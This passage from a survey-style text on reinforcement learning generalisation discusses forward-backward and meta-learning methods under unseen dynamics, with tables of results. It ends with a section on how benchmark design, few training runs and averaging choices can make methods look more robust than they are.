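Bobrin and colleagues add an estimate of the dynamics. In their first method, Belief-FB, a transformer takes a short, reward-free recording from the current environment and summarises the dynamics as a vector h. Only the forward network F receives h, along with the policy code z, because giving h to the backward network B made results worse. Their second method, Rotation-FB, also draws the practice codes from a region around h, so that policies for different dynamics interfere less with each other.

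The table shows scores under dynamics that the agents had not met in training. Higher is better.

| Method | New room layouts | New mazes | Ant in new winds | Lower friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.20 |
| HILP | 0.20 | 0.25 | 410 | 0.30 |
| Forward-backward with environment label | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 | 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.40 | 0.45 | 550 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 | 0.55 |

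The agent with a label for each environment scored 0.90 on the training layouts and 0.10 on new ones. The network can use an arbitrary label to identify a layout it trained on, but the label gives it no information about a new layout.

The two new methods need a recording of random exploration in each test environment, so their generalisation is not strictly zero-shot. They did poorly when the recording was shorter than a 100-step episode, and random exploration may reveal too little in a more complex environment.

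Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much accuracy an agent loses under familiar conditions when it trains across different dynamics. A simulated humanoid had to copy recorded movements. When it trained under a single set of dynamics, its average position error was 117 under familiar conditions and 195 under unfamiliar wind and gravity. Training across many wind and gravity settings raised the first error to 133 and lowered the second to 152. Adding a network that infers the dynamics from recent experience reduced them to 122 and 146, which recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost under familiar conditions.

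Their full method, MetaBFM, combines this network with meta-reinforcement learning. The policy learns to maximise

(1 − α) Q_SF + α Q_R

Q_SF is the value estimated from successor features, and Q_R is the value learned from training-task rewards, an exploration bonus, or both. A user can change α after training. At α = 0, the agent pursues whatever new reward it infers from its own trials. At α = 1, with Q_R learned from task rewards only, it behaves like an ordinary meta-learning agent.

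Grigsby and colleagues trained one agent on 10,000 variations of a simulated walker, always rewarding it for walking forward. On new bodies, the agent walked about as well as ordinary meta-learning when α was set to 1, and was noticeably weaker when α was 0. When the new task was to walk backwards or crouch, ordinary meta-learning failed, while the agent at α = 0 kept improving over many episodes. A single network can therefore handle both new bodies and new tasks, but a person has to choose the α that suits the change. On MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the method matched ordinary meta-learning on 45 training tasks but failed on the five held-out ones at both settings.

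### Would a larger model remove the conflict?

An encoder that stores both the box and the lamp works for tasks A and B, so a large enough model might not need to leave either out. Freed and colleagues name DreamerV4 as an example of this approach. It learns a general representation from unlabelled video, but this requires a much larger model and much more data. The larger DreamerV3 model matched VIBES when the backgrounds were indoor scenes, which gives this approach limited support.

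The difficulty depends on how much the model has to store. The box alone has two states. Adding ten independent lamps, each on or off, raises that to 2,048 combinations, and the model needs enough varied data to learn which details behave independently.

When an encoder keeps information, the policy must also learn what to ignore. If the lamp happens to be red whenever the box is off the target during training, a policy for task A can rely on the lamp however good the encoder is. PIE-G's results suggest that broad pretraining protects against only some changes. It did well with new colours but failed when the camera moved and did less well in dark driving scenes, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the different kind of detail in its pretraining photographs. A larger encoder does not fix the ridge problem either, unless the model can observe the ridge or infer it from recent experience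 and update its predictions.

### How tests can mislead

Choosing settings by their test scores makes a method look better than it is. If a team tests 20 versions of a policy 20 times each, and every version has a true success rate of 50%, the best version will score about 70% on average. Choosing settings on a separate set of contexts avoids this. A whole field can overestimate its methods in the same way if everyone competes on the same benchmark. Yuan and colleagues found that methods that had led on earlier visual benchmarks did less well on theirs.

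Too few training runs can hide failures. When Freed and colleagues removed the adversary from VIBES, two of six runs never learned to turn a tap. Someone who had done only three of those six runs would have had a one-in-five chance of seeing no failures.

Test contexts can also be too similar to the training ones to show differences between methods. In one of Grigsby and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to reach a hidden goal in unknown wind, and the training goals never lay in the upper-left quarter of the map. MetaBFM and ordinary meta-learning did almost equally well on new goals in the other three quarters, and MetaBFM was clearly better only on goals in the missing quarter. Jeen trains at 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal mass and damping, then tests at the normal values, which are inside the training range, and at twice normal, which is outside it.

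The ranking of two methods can depend on how the changes are grouped before averaging. Across the three visual changes to the robot-hand tasks (new colours, video backgrounds and camera changes), PIE-G averages 44% and SGQN 38%. But if new colours and video backgrounds are counted as one change, because both alter appearance, and the camera as another, SGQN averages about 42% and PIE-G about 37%. Wibowo and colleagues recommend reporting what changed, by how much, and whether the agent kept learning, and limiting any claim of robustness to those conditions.

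Relative losses can mislead in the same way as the generalisation gap. In the driving task's hardest weather, DrQ lost about 40% of its training return, compared with about 51% for SRM, but SRM's return was higher, at 45 compared with 23. Yuan and colleagues suspect that DrQ lost less because its agent had learned to choose its actions in much the same way whatever it saw.
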